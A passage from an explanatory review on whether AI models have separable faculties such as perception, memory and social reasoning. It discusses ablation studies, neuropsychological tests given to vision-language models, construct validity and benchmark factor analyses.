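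Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, looked for attention heads that specialise in seeing or in reasoning. GPT-4.1 broke visual questions into steps and labelled each step with one of eight functions, such as low-level vision (colour, shape and size), mathematics or inference. People checked the labels. For each head, the researchers trained classifiers to tell from its activity which function a step needed, and they suppressed the top 10 percent of heads for each function. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, accuracy on low-level vision was 12.9 percent with the low-level vision heads suppressed, compared with 71.0 percent with random heads suppressed. Accuracy on mathematics was zero with the mathematics heads suppressed, compared with 65.9 percent with random heads suppressed.

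A model that failed at everything would give the same figures, so these figures don't show that vision and mathematics use separate heads. Jiang and colleagues also report that suppressing the heads for one function harmed that function more than suppressing the heads for another did, which is better evidence. But each head's classifier also received the average activity of its whole layer, so a head could score well because of its neighbours. Selecting parts by their activity also failed for Jamaa and colleagues, in models with and without vision.

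### Failures to see and failures to reason

Most research on this question examines only the models' answers. A common method is to replace the picture with an accurate description. If a model that failed with the picture then answers correctly, it could reason about the scene but hadn't seen it properly.

*Lost in Perception* (2026) applies this method to physics problems. When given perfect captions written by people, Gemini 2.5 Flash recovered 61.0 percent of the failures that began with a perception error, while Llama 4 Maverick recovered 7.0 percent. The recovery rate depends on a model's reasoning as well as its perception, because a model that would have got the physics wrong anyway still fails with a good caption.

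*Perception or Reasoning?* (2026) therefore measures, for each combination of model and benchmark, how many errors disappear when the model gets better visual information but does its own reasoning, and how many disappear when a stronger reasoner works from what the model itself perceived. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, of which better information fixes 50 and better reasoning fixes 40, with 20 errors in both groups. Those 20 have no single cause, and another 30 remain after either change alone. The main limitation can also differ between models on the same benchmark.

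The share of errors attributed to perception depends on where researchers draw the line between perception and reasoning. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classifies 8,573 failures by 24 models on visual tasks that people find intuitive. It attributes 53 percent to perception, 41 percent to latent inference and 5 percent to abstract reasoning. If latent inference means working out what a picture implies but doesn't show, it could count as either perception or reasoning. Perception would account for 94 percent of the failures if latent inference counted as perception, and 53 percent if it counted as reasoning.

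A reasoning test may mostly measure perception. In ARC-type puzzles, the solver must infer a rule from a few coloured grids. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) attributes about 80 percent of models' failures on such puzzles to misidentified objects, based on the models' written reasoning. *VisRes Bench* (2025) reports that models reasoned well from text descriptions but performed near chance on most of its tasks when given images.

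Models can also see something and fail to use it. *See, Think, Use* (2026) tests whether a model's answer follows what the model itself perceived, using pairs of images that call for different answers to the same question. Answers usually did, except on images that contradict a common expectation, as a picture of a five-legged dog would. Having the model mark the relevant objects before answering corrected this, provided it marked them accurately. In *Seeing is not Enough* (2026), adding visual annotations to the images hardly improved the decisions of five leading models. Telling the models to inspect, then judge, then decide raised accuracy above 87 percent in four of the five.

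### Information that doesn't reach the answer

*Grid2Matrix* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the information in an encoder with the whole model's output. The model sees a grid of coloured cells and must write the number that stands for each cell's colour. With three colours, GPT-5-mini transcribed 97.3 percent of 6 × 6 grids perfectly but no 9 × 9 grids. Gemini 3 Flash transcribed 97.3 percent of the 9 × 9 grids perfectly but no 20 × 20 grids.

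In two open models, Zhang and colleagues trained a small probe to read the grid from the encoder's output. On 12 × 12 grids, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote the right number for 35.0 percent of cells, about chance. The probe on its encoder got every cell right even on 32 × 32 grids. They call this gap digital agnosia, after a neurological condition in which people have normal visual sensation but can't recognise what they see.

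The probe shows that the encoder preserved the colours, but this is perception only in a weak sense. On a 32 × 32 grid each cell fills one patch, so the probe only has to classify each patch by colour, which is just as easy to do from the original pixels. Writing out 144 numbers in order is also a separate task from perceiving the colours. Both open models generally became less accurate towards the right and the bottom of the grid, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as losing track of position. Much of the cause lies outside the encoder, since the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL did far better than the 8-billion-parameter version, which has the same type of encoder.

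### Giving models a patient's tests

In *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests*, Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2025) gave 51 tests of vision to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. More than half came from batteries that clinicians and researchers use to assess patients. Clinicians consider a patient impaired on a test if the score is more than two standard deviations below the healthy average. By that rule, GPT-4o and Claude were each impaired on 18 of the 50 tests with suitable norms, and Gemini on 16. If scores are normally distributed, a healthy person would score that low on about one test in 50.

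All three models had similar strengths and weaknesses. They named ordinary objects at least as well as people did, even from silhouettes, but struggled to compare simple lines, match unfamiliar shapes or read overlapping letters. Part of this contrast may come from the type of task, because most of the naming tasks were in the object-recognition group. Some tests had only five trials, so a single mistake lowered the score by 20 percentage points.

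These models date from 2024, and newer ones are better but still uneven. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scores 68.9 on recognising contours but 27.5 on counting, while GPT-5.6 Sol scores 24.6 and 10.7.

In the University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026), Storrs says that a person who performed like the 2024 models would probably be diagnosed with visual form agnosia. This condition makes it hard to interpret shapes and patterns, and damage to the visual cortex can cause it. But patients usually have trouble recognising objects too. Some people reportedly recognise objects but fail at simpler shapes, though Storrs calls this pattern "incredibly rare".

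A model could match the patient's profile perfectly without having the same deficit. Suppose two models both name 95 percent of objects correctly but pick the longer of two lines only half the time. In one, the encoder discards small differences in length. In the other, the encoder keeps them, but the language model never learned to use them. Researchers couldn't tell these cases apart from the models' answers, but they could by probing the encoder. A patient's low score may have yet another cause, an injury that removed an ability the patient once had. Storrs suggests that the tested models never acquired the ability, because their training data include many named objects but few precise descriptions of lines. She and Tangtartharakul couldn't check this inside the models, which are closed.

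In a December 2024 *BMJ* study, researchers gave chatbots a screening test for dementia. According to HealthDay's *Chatbot "Brains" May Slow with Age*, ChatGPT-4o scored 26 out of 30, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 25 and Gemini 1.0 16. The researchers compared the chatbots' poor visual and spatial scores to posterior cortical atrophy, a variant of Alzheimer's disease, and likened differences between older and newer versions to ageing. But an older version is an earlier product, and its weights don't deteriorate. The researchers acknowledge essential differences between brains and models (BMJ Group, 2024).

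Evidence that a model has a deficit matching a human one has to come from inside the model. EPFL (2026) reports that researchers found units in a vision-language model that respond strongly to written words, and switched them off. The model then had trouble reading but could still understand images and language in general, a result EPFL compares to dyslexia. If the effect is specific to those units, reading is partly separable from the rest of the model's vision, but this wouldn't show that dyslexia has the same cause.

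### Faces, objects and a map of the model

Perception itself can divide into parts without anyone designing the division, even in a network that does no reasoning. The human brain processes faces and objects in partly different areas, and in 2022 Katharina Dobs and colleagues investigated whether there is a computational reason for this. As *A tale of two lexica* recounts, a network trained only on faces was worse at classifying objects than one trained on objects, and the object-trained network was worse at classifying faces. They also trained a single network on both tasks, and it split into two largely separate subnetworks. This network showed a double dissociation between the two kinds of perception: ablating the parts that mattered most for faces harmed face recognition more than object recognition, and ablating the parts that mattered most for objects did the opposite.

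In June 2026, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues, in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, described a model that covers perception and thought together. They started from Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which accepts images, sound and text. They gave each unit a fixed place on a flat sheet, in imitation of the brain's cortex, with the vision and audio encoders side by side and the language model above them. They then trained the model, called Topo-Omni, to minimise

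loss = task loss + 20 × spatial loss

spatial loss = ½ × (1 − correlation between similarity and closeness)

Similarity is the correlation between two units' activities, and closeness is 1/(1 + the distance between the units). The spatial loss is lowest when units that respond alike are close together.

The researchers applied localizers from brain imaging and measured how selective the chosen units were with d′. In its usual form, d′ is the difference between the average responses to two conditions, divided by their standard deviation. If responses are normally distributed, it also gives the chance that a random item from the preferred condition produces the larger response, where 50 percent means no selectivity:

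| Contrast | d′ | Chance of a larger response |
|---|---|---|
| Language: sentences or non-words | 1.39 | 84% |
| Multiple demand: arithmetic or stories | 0.54 | 65% |
| Theory of mind: false beliefs or outdated photographs | 0.15 | 54% |

The spatial loss rewards clustering, and units selective for each contrast did form clusters on the sheet. A version trained on the same data without this loss had selective populations of similar size and strength, but they were scattered over the sheet. The clusters therefore show that a simple rule can produce a brain-like layout, and they make it easier to target a group of units, but they are not evidence that the spatial loss made the model's faculties more separate.

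For these three contrasts, the researchers gave the text directly to the language model, bypassing both encoders, so the results don't compare perception with thought. Arithmetic problems also differ from stories in vocabulary, which could explain part of the 0.54. The theory-of-mind selectivity is so weak that, when the researchers mapped the clusters, no unit passed the strict significance threshold they used for the other contrasts.

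AlKhamissi and colleagues intervened only on the visual clusters. When they suppressed the most face-selective units in the vision encoder, the model almost completely failed to identify faces but could still largely identify bodies, scenes and objects. Suppressing the units for those other categories hardly affected face identification. However, they suppressed units by subtracting the average difference between faces and other stimuli, which may have pushed the model towards wrong answers instead of only removing information. Pushing in the other direction made the model report faces in nearly everything it was shown.

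The face units had a d′ of only 0.36, less than the arithmetic units' 0.54, so d′ is a poor guide to which units a model depends on. Suppressing the arithmetic and theory-of-mind units might have a large effect or none. A search not restricted to the vision encoder found units selective for visual categories in the language model as well, so the visual results don't place all of perception in the encoder.

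### Does a text-only model perceive anything?

DeepMind's taxonomy defines perception as extracting and processing sensory information. A text-only model receives tokens rather than light or sound, so on a strict reading it has nothing to perceive. The best candidate for something like perception is how its early layers assemble tokens into words. A tokenizer might split "agnosia" into "agn", "os" and "ia", none of which means anything close to the whole word. Attention heads have to combine these fragments before the later layers can use the word's meaning.

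This resembles perception because it turns arbitrary pieces of input into something the rest of the model can use. When Nikankin and colleagues swapped components, the ones that handled pictures couldn't replace the ones that handled lists, which also suggests that text needs its own input processing. But Mahowald and colleagues would count word formation and word meaning as language, and recognising that three fragments make a known word also depends on memory.

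An ablation experiment could test whether word assembly is a separate stage. Researchers would switch off the parts of the model that join word fragments, then ask pairs of questions that differ only in whether a key word is whole or split into fragments. If the model failed only on the split versions, whether the questions involved arithmetic, syllogisms or other people's feelings, then it would have an input stage separable from reasoning, as sight is.

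## Do the human categories describe models better than others would?

Researchers who look for faculties in a model usually start with the human categories. They collect tests of language, memory or social reasoning, then search for the parts of the model that performance on each set depends on. Even when they find such parts, another way of grouping the tasks might describe the model better. Psychologists have faced a similar problem since they began measuring attributes, such as intelligence, that nobody can observe directly.

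### What would justify a category?

An employer who tests applicants with wooden blocks needs to know only whether the test predicts good work. But no single outcome can show whether a questionnaire measures anxiety, because anxiety isn't identical to any one of its signs. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) called such an attribute a construct and explained how to defend the claim that a test measures it.

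In one of Cronbach and Meehl's examples, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. If scores also correlate at 0.55 with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt students' thinking, and hardly at all with their career aims, anxiety becomes the better interpretation. The evidence is the whole pattern of correlations, including those that should be near zero. Cronbach and Meehl called the system of laws that links a construct to observations and to other constructs a nomological network, and they held that this network gives the word "anxiety" its meaning.

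They didn't expect the constructs behind tests to be physiological, but the same reasoning works for mechanisms. If "memory" describes a real division inside a model, three things should be true:

- Different tests of memory depend largely on the same parts (convergent validity).
- Tests of other faculties depend much less on those parts (discriminant validity).
- Knowing that a new task tests memory helps to predict which ablations will harm it, and helps more than rival ways of classifying the task.

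Convergent validity is hard to establish because the tests have to differ in method. A researcher who tests recall only with multiple-choice questions may find shared parts that just handle multiple-choice questions. Factual memory already looks doubtful by this standard, since Elhelo and colleagues found that removing the parts that recall a fact in one format had little effect on recall of the same fact in another.

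Negative results are ambiguous too. Cronbach and Meehl pointed out that when two tests of one construct don't correlate as expected, the fault may lie in either test or in the construct. When Han and colleagues patched the neurons for one social task, performance on other social tasks fell only slightly. Some of their nine tasks may have measured social reasoning badly, or models may have no single unit for social reasoning.

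### Do benchmark scores follow the human pattern?

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, wants AI researchers to adopt Cronbach and Meehl's method rather than either of two alternatives. Denny Borsboom holds that a reasoning test is valid only if reasoning exists in whoever takes it and differences in reasoning cause differences in scores. Freiesleben thinks nobody can yet show this for models, because researchers have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things such as adding numbers or representing the Golden Gate Bridge. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane instead judge validity by whether the evidence supports a particular interpretation or use of a score. Freiesleben thinks this leaves the meaning of "reasoning" too vague.

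Under his proposal, researchers would write down the network before building any test. Borrowing from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, they might define reasoning through tasks such as continuing sequences, solving syllogisms and planning, and predict that it correlates with working memory but not with emotional intelligence. They would then validate a benchmark for each narrow task, combine the results into a weighted reasoning score, and check the predicted correlations across many models.

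If a prediction fails, Freiesleben would often suspect the benchmarks first, since methods for validating them are immature. That is sensible for now, but if researchers blame the test every time, no result can count against the human categories. Revising the network instead would change what they mean by "reasoning".

The human categories haven't described models well so far. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes a 2024 study in which Ilić and Gignac assigned benchmark tasks to human factors, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge. They tested this structure on 591 models and couldn't get an acceptable fit. A simpler structure did fit, with one factor that combined reading and writing with specialised knowledge, and a general factor that influenced every score.

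Kearns suspects that the general factor is a stand-in for model size, which has no close counterpart in tests of people. Ordinary factor analysis explains a model's scores as

x = Lf + e

where x is the list of scores, f is a shorter list of hidden capabilities, L holds the strength of each test's dependence on each capability, and e is error. Kearns's structured capabilities model adds a second equation,

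f = w log n + r

where n is the model's number of parameters, w sets how much each capability grows with size, and r is whatever size doesn't explain. It also corrects for the way scores level off near chance and near 100 percent.

Kearns fitted these models to the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles that includes working out dates and spotting sarcasm. In the ordinary analysis, one factor accounted for 72 percent of the variance that the factors jointly explained. In the structured model, the three largest accounted for 41, 36 and 14 percent. Kearns concludes that the general factor was an illusion created by scale. But a version that kept the correction for levelling off and left out size gave almost the same split, at 41, 37 and 14 percent. The correction was therefore enough to break up the general factor, and these figures don't show that size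 caused it. How the variance divides among factors also depends on how the analyst rotates them, and many rotations fit the same data equally well.

Kearns's second experiment comes closer to comparing groupings, because it tests predictions about new tasks. For each of the 19 tasks, Kearns estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18, used the lowest-scoring 80 percent of models to link those capabilities to the left-out task, and predicted the scores of the top 20 percent. The average squared error was 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for an existing method based on principal components, and 3.561 for model size alone. The structured model's advantage over principal components wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70 percent of it came from a single task, on temporal sequences. The structured model predicted better than size alone on all 19 tasks, so the tasks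 have something in common besides their dependence on size, though it could just be an overall level of ability.

The factors don't look much like human faculties. The largest joined counting objects with recommending films. The second joined spotting sarcasm with logical deduction, though a psychologist would probably have put sarcasm under social cognition and deduction under reasoning. The third covered tasks that involve keeping track of something over several steps. Kearns didn't test a human grouping on the same left-out tasks, which would have compared the two directly.

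Even if the human categories fit well, they would describe how models differ from one another, not how any one model works. People with long arms usually have long legs, but arms and legs are separate limbs. Likewise, larger models may be better at both grammar and arithmetic even if ablation can impair one without the other.

### Questionnaires made for people

Personality questionnaires fit models worse still. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, reviews studies in which the factors psychologists established in people fitted models' answers poorly. A model's answers may describe it as both an extrovert and an introvert. On some tests, trivial changes to the prompt, such as extra spaces, can shift accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Such instability limits what a test can reveal. Lin notes that a test's correlation with any other measure can't exceed the square root of its reliability,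 so a test with a reliability of 0.40 can't have a correlation above about 0.63, even if it measures the right thing.

The questionnaires may therefore be at fault. Lin cites studies in which measures designed for models did better. One team inferred models' values from text they had written freely, and largely recovered the circular pattern that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz had described in people, in which compatible values are next to each other. Another team used word associations instead of self-reports, and its scores correlated above 0.85 with the sentiment of the models' writing.

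These successes do not show that models share human faculties. They concern values and sentiment, not abilities such as memory. Models also learn from text written by people whose values follow Schwartz's pattern, so they could reproduce that pattern as they reproduce grammar.

The reliability of two tests limits how strongly their scores can correlate. A similar limit applies to circuit searches, since the circuits found for two tests of one faculty can hardly share more parts than the circuits found by two searches on the same task.

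### How an observer can build the answer in

Cronbach and Meehl describe a researcher who builds an intelligence test from seven kinds of task, including vocabulary, arithmetic, general knowledge and reaction time. Scores on four of them correlate strongly, and the researcher decides intelligence is skill with words. Then a block puzzle, which the tester explains in mime, turns out to depend on the same factor as those four tasks. "Skill with words" had seemed right only because of the tasks the researcher happened to include.

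In 2010 the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack made a similar point with a thought experiment. If brain scanners had existed in the 1860s, researchers would have used them to look for the mental faculties people believed in then. They would almost certainly have found brain areas that responded to each one, and might have taken this as proof that those categories were right.

AI researchers can make the same mistake. If someone selects ten arithmetic tasks and ten tasks about emotions, then uses an algorithm to sort them into two groups, the groups will probably be arithmetic and emotions. The boundary might be much less clear if the tasks included splitting a restaurant bill fairly and guessing how long a friend will stay angry. Han and colleagues' four groups are still informative, because the neurons might not have divided along the domains that the tasks came from, but another grouping could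 still describe the model better.

Letting an algorithm choose the groups reduces this problem without removing it. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, sorted the neurons of three Qwen2.5 models and a set of prompts at the same time, putting each neuron and each prompt in exactly one module. They looked for the arrangement with the highest value of

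average activity within modules × balance of module sizes

A module's size is its number of neurons times its number of prompts, and the balance is the harmonic mean of the sizes, so a small module lowers it sharply. Two modules of size 100 have a balance of 100, while modules of 190 and 10 have a balance of 19. The resulting modules matched subjects such as programming, mathematics and writing. When Yu and colleagues asked for 20 modules instead of 10, writing split into creative, formal and professional writing.

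These are closer to school subjects than to faculties, and the method favoured a result of this kind. The team chose a balanced selection of prompts from labelled categories. The scoring rule would also penalise a division into one large shared mechanism and several small special ones, even if the model really worked that way. Modules from a standard clustering method fitted the categories almost as well. In the largest model, with 20 modules, a simple classifier could identify a prompt's category from the activity of the team's modules 82 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for the clustering modules. The main experiments measured only activity, so they can't show whether the model needs a module to handle its subject.

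Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, object that researchers who use small, hand-picked sets of prompts assume that a model's computations follow human task categories. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts, mainly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text. For each prompt, they recorded the five most influential neurons in each layer at the last token. They linked neurons that appeared together unusually often, then used an algorithm to divide the resulting network into communities.

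The researchers then tested the communities on new prompts. A community passed if removing it changed the model's prediction, and if keeping it while ablating nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same layers preserved the prediction. One community consists of six neurons that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". Removing them changed the probability of the model's top choice by an average of 0.42. When the researchers instead kept them, along with four neurons that ranked among the most influential on more than 20 percent of all prompts, and ablated the other 86,000 or so in those six layers, the probability changed by only 0.08.

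Most of the communities have functions that don't correspond to any faculty in psychology. Of those that Shilov and colleagues classified, 42.3 percent complete common phrases such as "make up", and 19.5 percent suppress particular tokens. Only 3.7 percent retrieve information or compute, and no class corresponds to social reasoning or logic.

But the search may have missed faculties that exist. The communities explained the contribution of at least one layer on only 10.3 percent of new prompts, compared with 3 percent for a random baseline. The search also looked only at the last token, which favours simple decisions about the next word over reasoning that develops across a text. Human categories also entered at the final step, because the researchers wrote the list of classes before asking a language model to sort the communities into them.

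### Neuroscientists dispute their own categories

By 2005, researchers had linked an area on the underside of the left temporal lobe to reading words, naming pictures and reading Braille by touch, depending on which tasks they studied. That year Cathy Price and Karl Friston argued that an area's label should name an operation that explains all of its responses, and suggested "sensorimotor integration" for this one. Such a broad label fits the evidence, but few future results could contradict it.

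Poldrack worried instead about reverse inference, in which a researcher infers a mental process from activity in a brain area. In 2006 he tested this kind of inference for Broca's area, which textbooks associate with language. In a large database of imaging experiments, the area was active about 2.3 times as often in language experiments as in others. Someone who thinks a task is 50% likely to involve language should therefore raise that probability to only about 70% after seeing activity there. Poldrack later called for an explicit cognitive ontology, a list of mental processes and their relations to tasks that researchers could test and revise.

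In 2010, Michael Anderson examined 1,469 imaging experiments on eleven kinds of task, including language, memory, reasoning and vision, and found that a typical area of the cortex was active in nine of the eleven. According to his theory of neural reuse, evolution puts old circuits to new uses, and faculties differ mainly in how areas work together. The figure may overstate how much the tasks share, because an area can be active in a task without being necessary for it, and one area can contain several circuits with different functions. But if Anderson is broadly right, a model whose parts each serve several faculties may resemble a brain more than a model with a separate part for each faculty does.

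### Sorting tasks by operation

GPT-2 Medium reuses a mechanism across the name and colour tasks that Merullo and colleagues compared. In both tasks, the model detects a repeated word and uses the repetition to decide which other word to copy. The repetition marks the name to avoid in the name task and the object whose colour the model should give in the colour task. The two circuits differ mainly in a few attention heads that pass on or act on this signal.

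A human category could also have predicted some overlap, since Hanna and colleagues count both tasks as functional rather than formal competence. But they also count choosing a plausible end year for a war as functional, and Merullo and colleagues note that the circuit for this task in GPT-2 small shares essentially no heads with the circuit for names. Choosing the year requires comparing numbers, not copying. The operation each task requires therefore predicts both results, while the functional label predicts only the overlap. This is weak evidence, because it rests on three hand-picked tasks and two sizes of model, and Merullo and colleagues say they have no exact way to quantify overlap. Still, the edit that damaged arithmetic and factual recall but spared logic also had effects that did not match the human categories.

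A fair contest would need tasks that combine each faculty with each operation:

| Operation | Formal reasoning | Social reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Given x = 7 and y = 4, what is x? | Ana feels proud and Ben feels bored. What does Ana feel? |
| Lookup | What is 7 × 8? | What do people say when someone sneezes? |
| Comparison | Is 52 greater than 37? | Is losing a parent worse than losing a pen? |

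If the human categories are right, ablating the parts for one question should mainly harm the others in its column. If operations matter more, it should mainly harm the other question in its row. Researchers could add rival groupings by format (such as multiple choice) and by the kind of training text in which the task usually appears (such as code, textbooks or novels). For every pair of tasks, they would fit

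damage = a + b₁(same faculty) + b₂(same operation) + b₃(same format) + b₄(same kind of text) + error

where "damage" is the drop on one task after ablating the other's parts, and each bracket is 1 if the tasks match and 0 if they don't. Suppose that ablating the parts for "Is 52 greater than 37?" costs 15 points on the question about losing a parent but only 3 on 7 × 8. Results like that would make b₂ larger than b₁.

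The researchers would have to fit the equation on some tasks and predict the damage on others, because a scheme with many small groups could otherwise score best by fitting noise. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. Han and colleagues came closest when they controlled for the similarity of their prompts, which tests the rival explanation that tasks share parts because their prompts are worded similarly.

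Some psychologists would object that reading off the value of x isn't reasoning. They would have a point, since people define faculties partly by the operations involved, and no set of tasks can completely separate faculties from operations. The comparison could still show whether naming the faculty adds anything once the operation is known.

### What should words like "memory" mean for a model?

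On one view, the human categories are natural kinds that any system will develop if it has to solve the problems people solve. The strongest evidence for this is that Han and colleagues found much the same four-way division in six models from four families. The strongest objection is that all of these models learned from human writing, and the researchers chose the tasks by human domain. Two tasks in the same domain also share less than a quarter of their top neurons on average, which is a small overlap if each domain is a single natural kind. The view would gain support if faculties described models better than operations did in a comparison like the one above, especially in models trained on something other than human text.

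On a second view, the human terms are useful descriptions of behaviour, whatever happens inside the model. DeepMind's taxonomy of ten faculties takes this approach. Freiesleben argues that if benchmark scores fit the expected network of relationships, this partly justifies using the vocabulary of human psychology for models, even if no matching causal structure exists. But the terms also lead people to expect human behaviour, and models can behave differently. Someone who can name a country's official language will nearly always pick it out of a list, but the models that Elhelo and colleagues tested often couldn't use a fact in one format that they could use in another. Saying that such a model "knows" the fact would mislead anyone who relied on that description to predict its answers.

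A third view is that existing words describe models too poorly to keep using. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that humans and machines have different concepts. They propose new words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that people want to teach machines. They demonstrated this with one new word that controls the length of a model's responses and another that makes the responses more varied.

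These examples show that new words can help people control a model, but not that the old ones fail to describe it, since length and variety are familiar ideas. A new word must also help people predict something. "The six neurons that follow 'an'" is precise, but it is useful only for text in which "an" has just appeared. Hewitt and colleagues want words detailed enough to be informative but general enough to reuse. Ordinary words such as "copying", "lookup" and "comparison" may already be at about the right level of detail.

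Researchers could also keep the old words and let their meanings change. Lin recommends computational analogs of psychological constructs, which keep a construct's role in explanations without assuming a human mechanism. An analog of introspection, for instance, would be a system's ability to monitor, control and accurately report on its own activations. Cronbach and Meehl give temperature as an example of such a change in meaning. People first judged heat by touch, and they trusted thermometers partly because the readings agreed with what they felt. The readings then proved more regular than touch, and physicists built a theory around them. People still use the word "temperature", but they now trust a thermometer over touch when the two differ.
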